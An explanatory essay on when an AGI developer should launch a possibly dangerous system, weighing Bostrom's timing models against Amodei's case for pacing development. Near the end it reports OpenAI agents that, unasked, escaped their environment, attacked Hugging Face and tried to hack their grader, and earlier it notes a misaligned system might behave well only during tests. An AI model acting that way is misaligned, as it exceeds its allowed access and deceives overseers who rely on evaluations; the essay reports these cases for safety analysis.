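# How an AGI developer should act when the first system might be dangerous

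## The decision and a worked example

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Several companies are trying to build it. A safe AGI could greatly speed up medical research, and its builders hope it would cure most diseases. A dangerous one might pursue aims nobody intended, and if it were capable enough, people might be unable to switch it off.

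Suppose a developer is about to finish the first AGI, which we will call the first system. Its staff think the system is probably safe, but they cannot rule out that launching it, or putting it to wide use, would cause a catastrophe. By catastrophe we mean irreversible harm on a world scale, such as human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over AI. The launch risk is the probability that launching on a given date causes a catastrophe. What should the developer do?

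The developer could launch now. It could wait, keeping the finished system inside the company while researchers test and repair it. If the system is not quite finished, the developer could advance more slowly so that safety work can catch up with each gain in capability. It could launch something limited, such as a weaker model or the full system for a few hundred users under close watch. Or it could stop, and leave the system unfinished or unused until someone shows that it is safe, which might take decades or never happen. The developer can also combine these options, for example by moving slowly for two years, waiting three months once the system is finished, and then letting in a first group of users.

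### Two ways to be wrong

The choice is hard because the developer can err in either direction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that forgoing the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves authoritarian powers to build it, and that building it too fast is reckless.

| | The system is in fact safe | The system is in fact dangerous |
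|---|---|---|
| **The developer launches** | The benefits begin | Catastrophe, which nobody can undo |
| **The developer holds back** | The benefits come later, and people die whom the system could have saved | No catastrophe, and time to repair the system |

The developer has to choose a row (launch or hold back) without knowing the column (whether the system is safe or dangerous). Launching a dangerous system is irreversible, but a developer that holds back a safe one can still launch it next month or later.

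People who die during a delay cannot be brought back, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom bases his argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) on these deaths, which he puts at 170,000 a day. On his view, launching is like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, and Russian roulette is a misleading comparison because someone who declines to play stays healthy. Bostrom also warns that a pause meant to be brief could become a permanent ban. Holding back would then be irreversible too, but for political reasons, since the delay itself doesn't prevent a later launch.

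### Expected value and attitudes to risk

The standard way to compare such gambles is by expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket that pays £100 one time in ten has an expected value of £10.

People differ in how they treat a gamble once they know its expected value. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, uses the example of an even chance of winning or losing £5,000, which has an expected value of zero. A risk-neutral person ranks options by expected value alone, so they are indifferent to this bet. A risk-averse person turns it down, and would do so even if the prize were slightly larger. They will give up some expected value for a smaller chance of a very bad outcome.

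A risk-neutral decision-maker considers a 1 percent chance that all 8.2 billion people die exactly as bad as the certain death of 82 million. A risk-averse one may consider the gamble much worse. Neither is obviously irrational. Philosophers have several formal accounts of risk aversion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion among four major challenges to the prevailing theory that a rational person maximises expected utility. Utility is a measure of how desirable an outcome is.

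A more extreme position is that no benefit could justify any chance of death. Stefánsson points out that people who say this would presumably cross a street to pick up a £10 note they had dropped, and so accept a tiny chance that a car kills them. The reply has some force, but a pedestrian risks only their own life, while an AGI developer also risks other people's.

### Why waiting can be worth something in itself

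Even a risk-neutral person has a reason to delay an irreversible step if better information is coming. Economists call this reason option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, explains it with the example of a forest that could be cleared for farmland. Clearing the forest is irreversible, and nobody yet knows how much the forest is worth if preserved, because it might contain very valuable genetic material or little of value.

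The chapter illustrates this with made-up numbers. Suppose the owner waits one period and then learns whether the forest is valuable. If it is, keeping it brings a total of 320, while clearing it at that point brings 140. If it is worth little, keeping it brings 60 and clearing it still brings 140. An owner who waits can therefore get 320 in the first case and 140 in the second, rather than having to choose one course for both today.

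The argument for waiting applies only when there is uncertainty, the step is irreversible, and there is a real chance of learning something in the meantime. The OECD notes that delay gains nothing if the uncertainty will never be resolved. Its chapter also gives global warming as a harder case, because waiting for better science avoids an irreversible expense but lets irreversible warming continue. A developer that waits faces a similar problem, since deaths that AGI might prevent continue during the delay.

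*How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) argues that if regulators learn about AI's harms from its use in the real world, faster adoption generally does better than delay, because the harms come to light sooner. This case against waiting is plausible for effects on jobs but much less plausible for catastrophes, since nobody would be left to learn from an extinction. Economic Policy's summary of the study, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, notes that the argument is strong only where people can withdraw the AI or repair the damage later.

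A limited launch is appealing because it might let the developer learn about the system without committing to full deployment. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) finds that when society can learn about a technology's risks over time, gradual adoption is best. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how businesses adopt AI, treats a small pilot as a third choice beside full deployment and waiting. The firm spends a limited amount, learns something, and leaves the large decision for later. But a firm can abandon a pilot that goes badly, and an AGI developer may not be able to. The same paper cites earlier work in which a choice counts as a real option only if the possible loss is bounded. A trial of the first system meets that condition only if the developer can contain the system.

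### A system with a 2 percent launch risk

Suppose that launch risk is 2 percent today and that safety research halves it each year, to 1 percent after one year, 0.5 percent after two and 0.25 percent after three. It matters that the risk can fall. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the picture of AI as a roll of cosmic dice with fixed odds, because the builders' choices change the odds.

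The argument against waiting is that people die in the meantime. According to *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023), 63 million people died in 2025, out of a world population of about 8.2 billion. That is about 170,000 a day, or roughly 0.76 percent of humanity a year. Suppose a safe system would end most of these deaths. For simplicity, we count all of them. Suppose also that the catastrophe would kill everyone.

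The first year of waiting cuts launch risk by 1 percentage point, which saves 82 million lives in expectation. It also loses 0.76 percent of humanity, or about 62 million lives, so waiting that year is worthwhile. The second year cuts launch risk by only half a point, which saves 41 million lives in expectation but loses another 62 million, so waiting longer is not worthwhile.

| Years of waiting | Launch risk (percent) | Deaths during the wait (percent of humanity) | Total expected loss (percent of humanity) |
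|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.76 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.52 | 2.02 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.28 | 2.53 |

Two years of waiting come out very slightly worse than launching today. The best whole number of years is one. A developer free to pick any day would look for the lowest point of the total loss, which after t years is

L(t) = 2 × 0.5^t + 0.76t.

Because launch risk halves every year, it falls at any instant at a yearly rate of about 0.69 times its current size. Waiting loses 0.76 points a year, so the fall in risk matches that loss when launch risk reaches about 1.1 percent, after about ten and a half months.

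The general rule is to wait while the yearly fall in launch risk outweighs the yearly harm from waiting, and to launch once it no longer does. The size of the risk matters only because a larger risk has further to fall. By this rule, a developer should immediately launch a system with a 20 percent launch risk if nobody knows how to make it safer. Many people will find that absurd and take it as a sign that something in the set-up is wrong.

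The estimate of how many people would die because of waiting is also open to question. If a safe system would prevent only half of all deaths, a year of waiting would lose 0.38 percent of people, and the second year of waiting would be worthwhile. The timing of the cures matters less, because even if they came five years after launch, delaying the launch by a year would still delay them by a year. Bostrom, whose timing models rest on the same trade-off, uses a death rate of 2.5 percent a year, which comes from spreading deaths evenly over an average remaining life of 40 years. At that rate, even the first year of waiting isn't worthwhile. For a delay of a year or two, the lower rate of 0.76 percent is better because it reflects how many people actually die in a year.

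All of this assumes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now. On an impersonal view, which also counts future people, the main downside of waiting is the chance that humanity dies out from some other cause before the launch. If that chance were 0.1 percent a year, the rule would give a wait of four years.

### What the example takes for granted

The calculation assumes that the 2 percent is known. Stefánsson explains that economists call a bet on roulette risk, because a gambler can act as if the probabilities were known, and a bet on a football match uncertainty, because no one can work them out. A developer's estimate of launch risk looks far more like the football bet. New technologies may even have outcomes that nobody has thought of. Few people would trust an estimate of this kind to distinguish 1 percent from 4 percent, yet the answer depends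 on that difference. At 1 percent, the first year of waiting removes only half a percentage point and the developer should launch at once, whereas at 4 percent it should wait two years.

The assumption that risk halves every year is just as convenient. If safety research removed only a quarter of the risk each year, the first year would reduce it by half a percentage point and waiting would not be worthwhile, so slower progress would be a reason to launch sooner. Progress may also speed up or slip back. In the model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), safety research can yield more as the models under study grow stronger, but what researchers have learned loses value as capabilities advance. At one setting, it loses half its value with each unit of capability gained. If research might speed up later, a developer cannot decide whether to wait by looking only at the coming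 year, because a poor first year may be necessary for a very good third one.

The example also assumes that the developer has no rivals. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to AGI in which several players compete and the winner takes nearly everything. Under those conditions, waiting can become less valuable, and players can launch early even though they expect a loss after accounting for the risk.

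The single launch date is also a simplification. Bostrom concedes that such a system may arrive through a long series of advances and partial deployments, but says that using one date should not upset the main trade-off. A fixed date also leaves out what the developer learns before launch. If a test will be ready in six months and would catch half of all dangerous systems, with no false alarms, it is worth waiting for even if no one makes the system any safer in the meantime. Deaths over those six months come to 0.38 percent of humanity, while the test lowers the launch risk by one percentage point. The test is useless, however, if the developer intends to launch whatever the result. Bostrom observes that once tests like this exist, the developer needs a policy for what to do after each result, rather than a date chosen in advance.

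The decision to wait one year also depends heavily on risk neutrality. A developer that considered each percentage point of launch risk twice as bad as the certain loss of 1 percent of humanity would count the half-point reduction in risk from a second year as a full point, and would wait two years instead.

In December 2026 the companies closest to this choice are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, whose leaders all backed a slowdown in September, as Martin recounts in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. They have several options. Bostrom favors moving quickly and pausing briefly at the end. Amodei wants slower progress but rejects a stop or a pause. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt that could last decades. In polling cited by *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), 64 percent of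 Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. A developer could also build a less dangerous kind of system first.

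## The case for launching early with a short final pause

Bostrom gives the most fully developed argument for reaching AGI quickly and pausing briefly before launch, a strategy he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Bostrom structures the argument around a comparison with surgery. His patient has advanced coronary artery disease and would probably live for several more months without an operation, but the chance of a fatal heart attack, though small on any one day, keeps growing. Whether and when to operate depends on whether a better surgeon might become available, how much the patient minds waiting, and how good life would be afterward. Most of the paper consists of models that quantify these considerations for humanity as a whole.

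A real patient, though, decides for themselves whether to have surgery. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, complained on the forum LessWrong that the paper's analysis ignores the patient's wishes and lets a planner decide by adding up years of healthy life. People also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that the analysis can inform the choice no matter who makes it. Concern for one's children favors delay, but concern for aging parents favors speed. The wish that the world not end would need a separate analysis, which Bostrom left for possible future work.

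The paper assumes the person-affecting view and sets aside exotic possibilities such as our living in a simulation. Bostrom said in the same discussion that this view is worth examining as part of a larger whole, but that he would not adopt it all things considered. The models therefore identify the best launch date for people now alive, assuming they care only about the length and quality of their own lives.

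### Launch now or never

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching AGI with going without it. Global life expectancy at birth is about 73 years and the median person is a little over 30, so Bostrom gives the average person 40 more years without AGI. After a successful launch, medicine might hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent. Someone who faced that risk forever would live another 1,400 years on average. If launching kills everyone with probability x, the average person's expected remaining life after a launch is (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below about 97 percent.

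The general condition for launching is

x < 1 − (q0 · m1) / (q1 · m0).

Here m0 is the yearly chance of dying before AGI (1 in 40) and m1 is the yearly chance of dying after a successful launch (1 in 1,400). The quality of a year of life is q0 before the launch and q1 after it. If quality stays the same, the fraction is 40/1,400 and the threshold is 97.1 percent. If life becomes twice as good, the threshold rises to 98.6 percent.

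These thresholds are high because 1,400 years is so long. If AGI added only 20 years to the average remaining life, the threshold would be 33 percent. One commenter asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got the long lives. The gain averaged over everyone would then be a few hours, and the threshold would fall to about 1 in 80,000.

Bostrom conceded that the figure of 1,400 was somewhat arbitrary and said he used it to answer opponents of AI who had claimed or implied that AGI must shorten our lives. It works as a reply to them if one accepts the assumed medical advances. But it is nearly useless to a developer, because a developer also has the option of launching next year.

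### Choosing a date

The next model lets the developer wait while research reduces the launch risk by a constant proportion each year. If the launch happens after t years, the average person can expect this many more years of life:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t)) / m0 + e^(−m0·t) · (1 − p0·e^(−r·t)) / m1.

The first term is the years of life people get before the launch. The second is the chance of still being alive at the launch, times the chance that the launch goes well, times 1,400 years. The starting risk is p0, and r is the rate at which research reduces it. If research removes a fraction g of the risk each year, r is −ln(1 − g), so a risk that halves every year has an r of 0.69.

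The best waiting time is

t* = (1/r) · ln[ p0 · (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1) ],

or zero if that comes out negative. An equivalent and simpler rule is to launch as soon as the risk has fallen to (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r). The top of this fraction is the extra yearly chance of dying that people face because the launch has not happened. The bottom is mostly the speed of research.

Bostrom calculates how long it is best to wait before launching, for starting risks from 1 to 99 percent. At the low end, he usually finds that it is best to launch at once.

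| Share of the risk removed each year | Starting risk 1 percent | Starting risk 5 percent | Starting risk 20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent or less | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 10 percent | Launch at once | Launch at once | Wait 8 months |
| 50 percent | Launch at once | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years |
| 90 percent | Launch at once | Wait 8 months | Wait 1.3 years |
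| 99 percent | Wait 7 weeks | Wait 6 months | Wait 9.5 months |

In the last column, the waits grow longer and then shorter again as research speeds up. Waiting achieves almost nothing when research is very slow. A year at 1 percent progress lowers a 20 percent risk only to 19.8 percent, while 2.5 percent of people die. When research is very fast, nearly all the improvement arrives within months, so the best wait is short. A long wait is best only when the starting risk is very high and progress is slow but not negligible. With a starting risk of 99 percent, the best wait is more than 35 years if progress is 1 percent a year, and it is best never to launch if there is no progress.

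### Impatience and a better life

The calculations so far give a year of life in the year 3000 the same weight as next year. Many people care less about distant years simply because they are distant, and Bostrom models this with a discount rate of 3 percent a year. At that rate, an expected 1,400 years of life is worth about 33 years today, and the ordinary 40 years is worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice the ordinary one, instead of 35 times as much, so people should take fewer risks to get it. In the now-or-never choice, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97 to 44 percent. With a 20 percent starting risk and 10 percent progress a year, the best wait grows from 8 months to 2.6 years.

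A better life after AGI favors an earlier launch. If each year after the launch is twice as good as a year now, the same developer should launch at once. Discounting can then favor speed too, because an impatient person wants the good years to begin sooner.

Even if life after AGI would be infinitely good, the developer should still wait when the risk is high enough. If research halves the risk every year and the discount rate is 3 percent, that threshold is about 7.4 percent. Each year of delay reduces the value of a successful launch by 5.5 percent through deaths and discounting, and above the threshold the chance of success grows faster than that value shrinks.

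### The 2 percent system under these formulas

With Bostrom's death rate of 1 in 40 a year, launching a system whose launch risk halves every year is best once that risk is 3.4 percent or lower. The system with a 2 percent risk is already below that, so the developer should launch it today. Waiting would be worthwhile only if research removed at least about 70 percent of the risk each year.

With today's death rate of 0.76 percent a year, the formula instead gives a best wait of about a year, by which time the risk has fallen to just under 1 percent. This is slightly longer than the ten and a half months from the simpler calculation in the previous section, mainly because some people still die after a successful launch, so a delay loses a little less.

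Bostrom never addresses the gap between these death rates, although his own count of daily deaths matches the lower one. The higher rate, used in the models, would mean about 560,000 deaths a day. It may be a fair average for a wait of several decades, because the risk of death rises steeply with age, but the low-risk cases involve waits of months. The answer for the 2 percent system switches from waiting to launching at a death rate of about 1.5 percent, twice the real one.

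Correcting the death rate does not settle the matter, however, because the discount rate and the quality of life after AGI also count.

| Yearly death rate | Discount rate | Life after launch | Launch once risk is at or below | Best wait for the 2 percent system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 percent | None | As good as now | 3.4 percent | None |
| 0.76 percent | None | As good as now | 0.98 percent | 12 months |
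| 0.76 percent | 3 percent | As good as now | 0.94 percent | 13 months |
| 0.76 percent | 3 percent | Twice as good | 3.0 percent | None |

In the last row, launching today is best again, even with the real death rate. But the reason is now mostly impatience for better years, which seems a much weaker reason to risk everyone's life than 170,000 deaths a day. In the second row, waiting the full year raises average life expectancy only modestly, from 1,372 years to about 1,376.

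### Why a pause may be worth most at the end

The timing model's least realistic assumption is that safety research progresses at a constant rate, and Bostrom replaces it with a rate that changes over time. Before AGI exists, safety researchers must work on weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can run the real system under tight restrictions, look for failures, adjust it, and use its abilities to speed up their work. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at this point, a "safety windfall", followed by diminishing returns as researchers solve the easier problems.

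In the scenarios, research removes 5 or 10 percent of the risk each year before AGI exists. After that, the yearly rates are

- 70 percent for the first 3.6 months
- 25 percent for the following year
- 5 or 10 percent for five more years
- 2 percent from then on.

On this schedule, researchers remove 30 percent of the remaining risk in their first 3.6 months with the finished system. At 5 percent a year, they would need seven years to achieve the same reduction before the system was finished.

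The best pauses are therefore short. If AGI were available today, the developer should launch at once with a 1 percent risk, wait 3.6 months with a 5 percent risk, and wait 1.3 years with a 20 percent risk. These waits end exactly when research slows down. (These scenarios also assume the 3 percent discount rate, a doubled quality of life and mild risk aversion.)

Bostrom then considers a developer who can also shorten the time before AGI exists. Suppose AGI would normally take five years to build, research removes 5 percent of the risk in each of those years, and the starting risk is 20 percent. The best plan would be to skip the five years, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years before launching. The launch would come 3.7 years earlier than if the developer neither hurried nor paused. Hurrying stops making sense only at very high starting risks, around 80 percent and above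 in this scenario.

Critics dislike this part of the paper most. Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, reads it as a case for accelerationism and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself support any policy. He also says the length of a final pause is probably easier to choose than the date when AGI arrives, because that date depends on technical difficulty and competition.

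The argument for hurrying relies on a model in which a developer that rushes loses only some years of slow safety research. A real developer might also cut corners, train its staff badly or build a system that is harder to understand, and would then begin its pause with a higher risk than in the model. The burst of progress is another assumption. Researchers plausibly learn more from the real system than from its predecessors, but Bostrom does not measure how much more.

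If the burst is real, it can change the advice for the 2 percent system. If the risk is 2 percent on the day the system is finished and then falls on this schedule, then with today's death rate and no discounting, the developer should wait 3.6 months and launch at a risk of 1.4 percent. After that, research reduces the risk too slowly to justify the deaths that would occur during further delay. With all of Bostrom's own settings, the developer should still launch immediately.

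The best length for the pause also depends on how dangerous the world is in the meantime and on progress in medicine. Bostrom thinks a shorter pause would be better if systems just short of AGI made the world more dangerous, which they could do by spreading the ability to make biological weapons or by raising the chance of war. Better medicine would favor a longer pause. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, it might be best to launch in 50 years, since most people alive today could expect to live that long.

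Several commenters felt that Bostrom should have estimated how likely effective longevity medicine is without AGI, because the whole case for speed depends on its absence. Bostrom agreed that progress in this medicine would lengthen the optimal delay, but said that progress has been slow so far. AI short of AGI might speed it up, which Bostrom counts as another reason to schedule any pause as late as possible.

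### Letting test results decide

In the models above, the developer knows the risk. In another of Bostrom's models, the developer doesn't know it and runs safety tests. When the system first exists, its risk is 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, and the developer considers all seven equally likely. Research then lowers the actual risk on the schedule described above. Each time research removes another fifth of the risk, the developer runs a test, and the system's chance of failing it equals its current risk.

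The first test comes after about two months. By then the seven possible risks have each fallen by a fifth, and their average is 40 percent. The developer's risk estimate drops to 24 percent if the system passes and jumps to 64 percent if it fails. The developer keeps updating this way and launches when the expected benefit of more research and testing no longer justifies the delay.

A policy of this kind does better than any fixed launch date could, because the wait varies with the true starting risk even though the developer never learns what that risk is. In a scenario where AGI is available immediately, the average wait is 1.4 years if the true starting risk is 1 percent and 8.9 years if it is 99 percent.

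Testing can lead a developer to launch later or earlier. In one scenario it lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In another it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years, and the risk at launch rises from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. The developer is better off by its own standards in both cases, though never by more than 4 percent. Bostrom attributes the small gains partly to the tests being infrequent and weak. They can identify a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

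For the developer with a 2 percent risk, the value of such a test depends on what the 2 percent means. If every system of this kind has the same 2 percent chance of going wrong, this one will pass 98 percent of the time, and a pass provides no new information about the risk. If instead there is a 98 percent chance that the system is harmless and a 2 percent chance that it is certain to cause a catastrophe, a single test of this kind would show which it is. People usually mean something closer to the second when they talk about a system whose aims might be wrong. However, a system with the wrong aims might deliberately behave well during tests, and the model leaves out that possibility.

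### Old and young

The best launch date varies from person to person. A 90-year-old probably can't wait the ten years for a safer launch that a healthy 20-year-old can. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, ill, poor or unhappy should generally want an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and many of them have less time.

Prioritarianism, the view that benefits count for more when they go to people who are worse off, would bring the best launch date forward. One might object that the young deserve priority because someone of 85 has already had a full life. On that view, the best date would be much later. Bostrom replies that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which AGI might cure, and that many old people value extra years highly even now. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at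 most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

### Would the same reasoning permit killing people?

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the probability of catastrophe in these models can also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch kills. One commenter thought this undid much of the argument. If the models treat a 97 percent chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97 percent of people, then the now-or-never threshold would permit killing almost everyone so that the remaining 3 percent could live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that monstrous. The commenter added that the gamble is worse than the massacre for anyone who cares at all about future generations, since the survivors of a massacre could have children.

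Bostrom answered that the threshold shows only when life expectancy goes up, and that it would be highly misleading to call a 97 percent risk acceptable on that basis. The later models account for more than life expectancy. There may also be a moral difference between deliberately killing a random group of people and allowing a technology to proceed, even if the expected results are the same. A lottery that kills some people and spares others also creates great inequality between them, which matters to some people in its own right.

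The commenter was not satisfied, because the later models also allow launches at very high risk. In the timing model, a developer who starts with a 50 percent risk and makes 5 percent progress a year launches when the risk is 32 percent. Launching the system with a 2 percent risk is equivalent to accepting the certain death of 164 million people in return for very long lives for everyone else.

Bostrom is right that killing people differs from letting a technology go ahead, but none of the models includes that difference. Launching is not obviously innocent either, because the developer would be imposing the risk on billions of people who had no say. Anyone who rejects a massacre that would raise life expectancy accepts that other things matter too, so a rise in life expectancy is not enough to justify a launch.

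### A launch date that keeps moving

The same commenter also raised the problem that rerunning the model could delay the launch forever. Suppose the model gives a wait of three years today. A year later, the people then alive still have 40 years left on average, so the developer runs the model again and gets three years again.

This doesn't happen in the basic timing model, because the developer is waiting for the risk to fall to a fixed level. After a year of research the risk is lower, so the second calculation gives a wait of two years, and the third gives one.

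If the research failed and the 2 percent risk were still 2 percent after a year, a developer that still expected it to halve would wait another year, and perhaps another after that. But a sensible developer would learn from the failure. If it came to expect research to remove only a quarter of the risk each year, the formula with today's death rate would favor launching at once.

The objection does succeed against the risk-averse version of the model if the developer starts counting years of life afresh at each review. With a 50 percent risk and almost no safety progress, the best wait in that version is 1.9 years. The risk is then 49.9 percent, so the developer faces nearly the same decision again.

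Bostrom worries more about psychology and politics. A developer could keep putting off its launch, like a swimmer at the edge of cold water who has decided to go in but always prefers to jump a minute later. Or the people in charge might always be fairly young and healthy, so each new group would have its own reasons to delay the launch for a few decades. Rivals would probably prevent this, but a single dominant developer or an international body might postpone the launch forever.

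### Pauses that go wrong

Bostrom warns that real pauses may do more harm than good, even if a perfect one would be worthwhile. A pause that comes too early could seem pointless and make people less willing to pause when it matters. Development might move to less careful companies or countries, or into military programs that governments have exempted. Chips and algorithms might continue to improve, so that AI advances abruptly when the pause ends. Enforcing a worldwide ban could require a frightening amount of surveillance and control.

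wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, adds an economic danger. On this account, AI has advanced so quickly because investment has grown so quickly, and investment depends on momentum. A pause would break the momentum and probably bring on an "AI winter", a long period with little funding or progress. The pause would then last far longer than anyone had planned.

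A commenter who supports a pause objected that many of the dangers on Bostrom's list are dangers of a failed pause. The commenter argued that a successful pause would also stop work on chips and algorithms, and would end only when there was wide agreement that AI was safe or that the risk was worth accepting. This fairly describes what supporters want, but it doesn't make the failures less likely. A developer deciding whether to support a pause has to consider the pause that would probably result.

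Most of these dangers apply to pauses that governments impose on a whole industry. They apply much less to a developer that finishes its system and then waits a few months to launch it. Investors would have a finished product to look forward to, and no one would need to build an enforcement system. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive, partly because it ends by itself when a rival catches up, though this also means it cannot be long. He estimates that the leading company is currently a small number of months ahead, which might be just enough to cover the 3.6 months of fastest safety progress in the model.

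## The case for building more slowly

Bostrom thinks a developer should hurry to finish its system and do most of its waiting afterward. Amodei wants the developer to build more slowly, continuing to make its models more capable but only as fast as safety work can keep up.

Amodei calls this pacing. Companies would keep training new models but take enough time to safeguard each one and to align it, that is, get it to pursue the aims its builders intend. Outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. The argument rests on the claim that the size of the risk depends on how people build the technology. In the November essay, Amodei writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well researchers can see what is happening inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. The right choices could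 make the risks very small, though never zero.

On this view, the 2 percent launch risk in the worked example results from one way of building the system, and a slower way might have made it lower. Suppose the developer considers taking six extra months to build it. In six months, 0.38 percent of humanity dies, so the extra time is worthwhile only if it brings the launch risk below 1.62 percent. But the developer could instead finish on schedule and use the six months for a final pause. If research halves the risk each year, that pause would bring the risk down to 1.41 percent, so building more slowly is the better choice only if it lowers the risk further.

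Bostrom expects building more slowly to do worse than pausing once the system is finished, because he thinks researchers learn most from the finished system. The main reply is that a finished system may be dangerous to keep, even before launch. If there were a 0.1 percent chance each month that it would escape from the company and cause a catastrophe, a six-month pause would add 0.6 percentage points of risk and cancel everything the research had gained.

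### Why slow down now and not in 2023

In 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Amodei thinks this made little sense at the time because nobody could have used the time well. Those models could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception or hacking, so they were too simple to teach researchers much about alignment. He thinks researchers can learn far more from the ways today's models misbehave. If researchers had an extra year or two to work on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk.

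Two developments in 2026 persuaded Amodei that it was time to build more slowly. First, AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though nobody had asked them to and the attack had nothing to do with their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and the agents also tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was minimal, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

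The attack is also a reason to pace development rather than rely on a final pause. The agents had escaped the environment OpenAI intended for them, so a developer can't assume that a system is harmless before launch.

However, a developer could use the comparison with bacteria to put off slowing down every year. If researchers learn more from stronger models, next year's models should be better to study than this year's. Amodei's argument requires that today's models be good enough to learn from and that the critical ones be close. The Hugging Face attack is decent evidence that today's models are good enough, but it is much harder to judge how close the critical ones are.

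### Why keep building at all

Amodei thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are large, and safe AI seems possible. Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Another argument, which Amodei calls the "Race to the Top", is for building AI in a company that cares about safety. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei admits that this works best for a company in the lead and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

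In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic sets off two races, one toward safer practices and one toward superintelligence. He believes that even the best practices are inadequate, which would make this a poor trade. Anthropic could also influence its rivals from second place, though Amodei thinks it would influence them less.

Mowshowitz also doubts that skill and moderate caution can make the risks small, and thinks Amodei asserts that they can without arguing for it. Safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but that doesn't show they will work on systems far more capable than people. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. If Hubinger is right, slowing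 down helps only if researchers use the time to find a plan.

### Calls from inside the industry

Amodei's essays followed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed that July by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. They warned that companies may be close to automating AI research and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. No company or country wants to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

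The signatories asked for the ability to slow down, which is a weaker request than asking for an actual slowdown. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by Mowshowitz, quotes a comment by Daniel Eth that compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to keeping the brakes working and not attaching a rocket engine that nobody can switch off. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, signed but warned that a bad implementation could make things worse.

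OpenAI's leaders made similar arguments in September. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already paused parts of its model development after the Hugging Face attack.

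OpenAI also published figures on how much AI had sped up its research. According to Fortune (2026), the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in mid-August, and several teams stopped holding office hours because agents solved most of the problems that researchers used to bring. But people still chose the research priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed a person to step in at least once. So in September the need for human involvement still slowed the research, though by a shrinking amount.

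Pachocki also gave what may be the best argument against slowing down. He writes that the world will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents and invent new protections against other people's AI (quoted in Willison, 2026). A developer that slows down may leave the world without those defenses. Pachocki adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. The defensive systems would themselves have to be aligned, and he says no lab yet knows how to ensure that at full speed.

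### What Amodei proposes and what Anthropic has done

Amodei's September plan begins with embedded evaluators, outside experts with nearly the same access as employees. They would check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training methods and its finished models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Without such evaluators, outsiders would have to take a company's word that it had slowed down. Anthropic adopted this step on its own, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, now assesses its models and safety practices. The later steps, common limits among companies in democratic countries and then an agreement with authoritarian governments, require rivals to take part.

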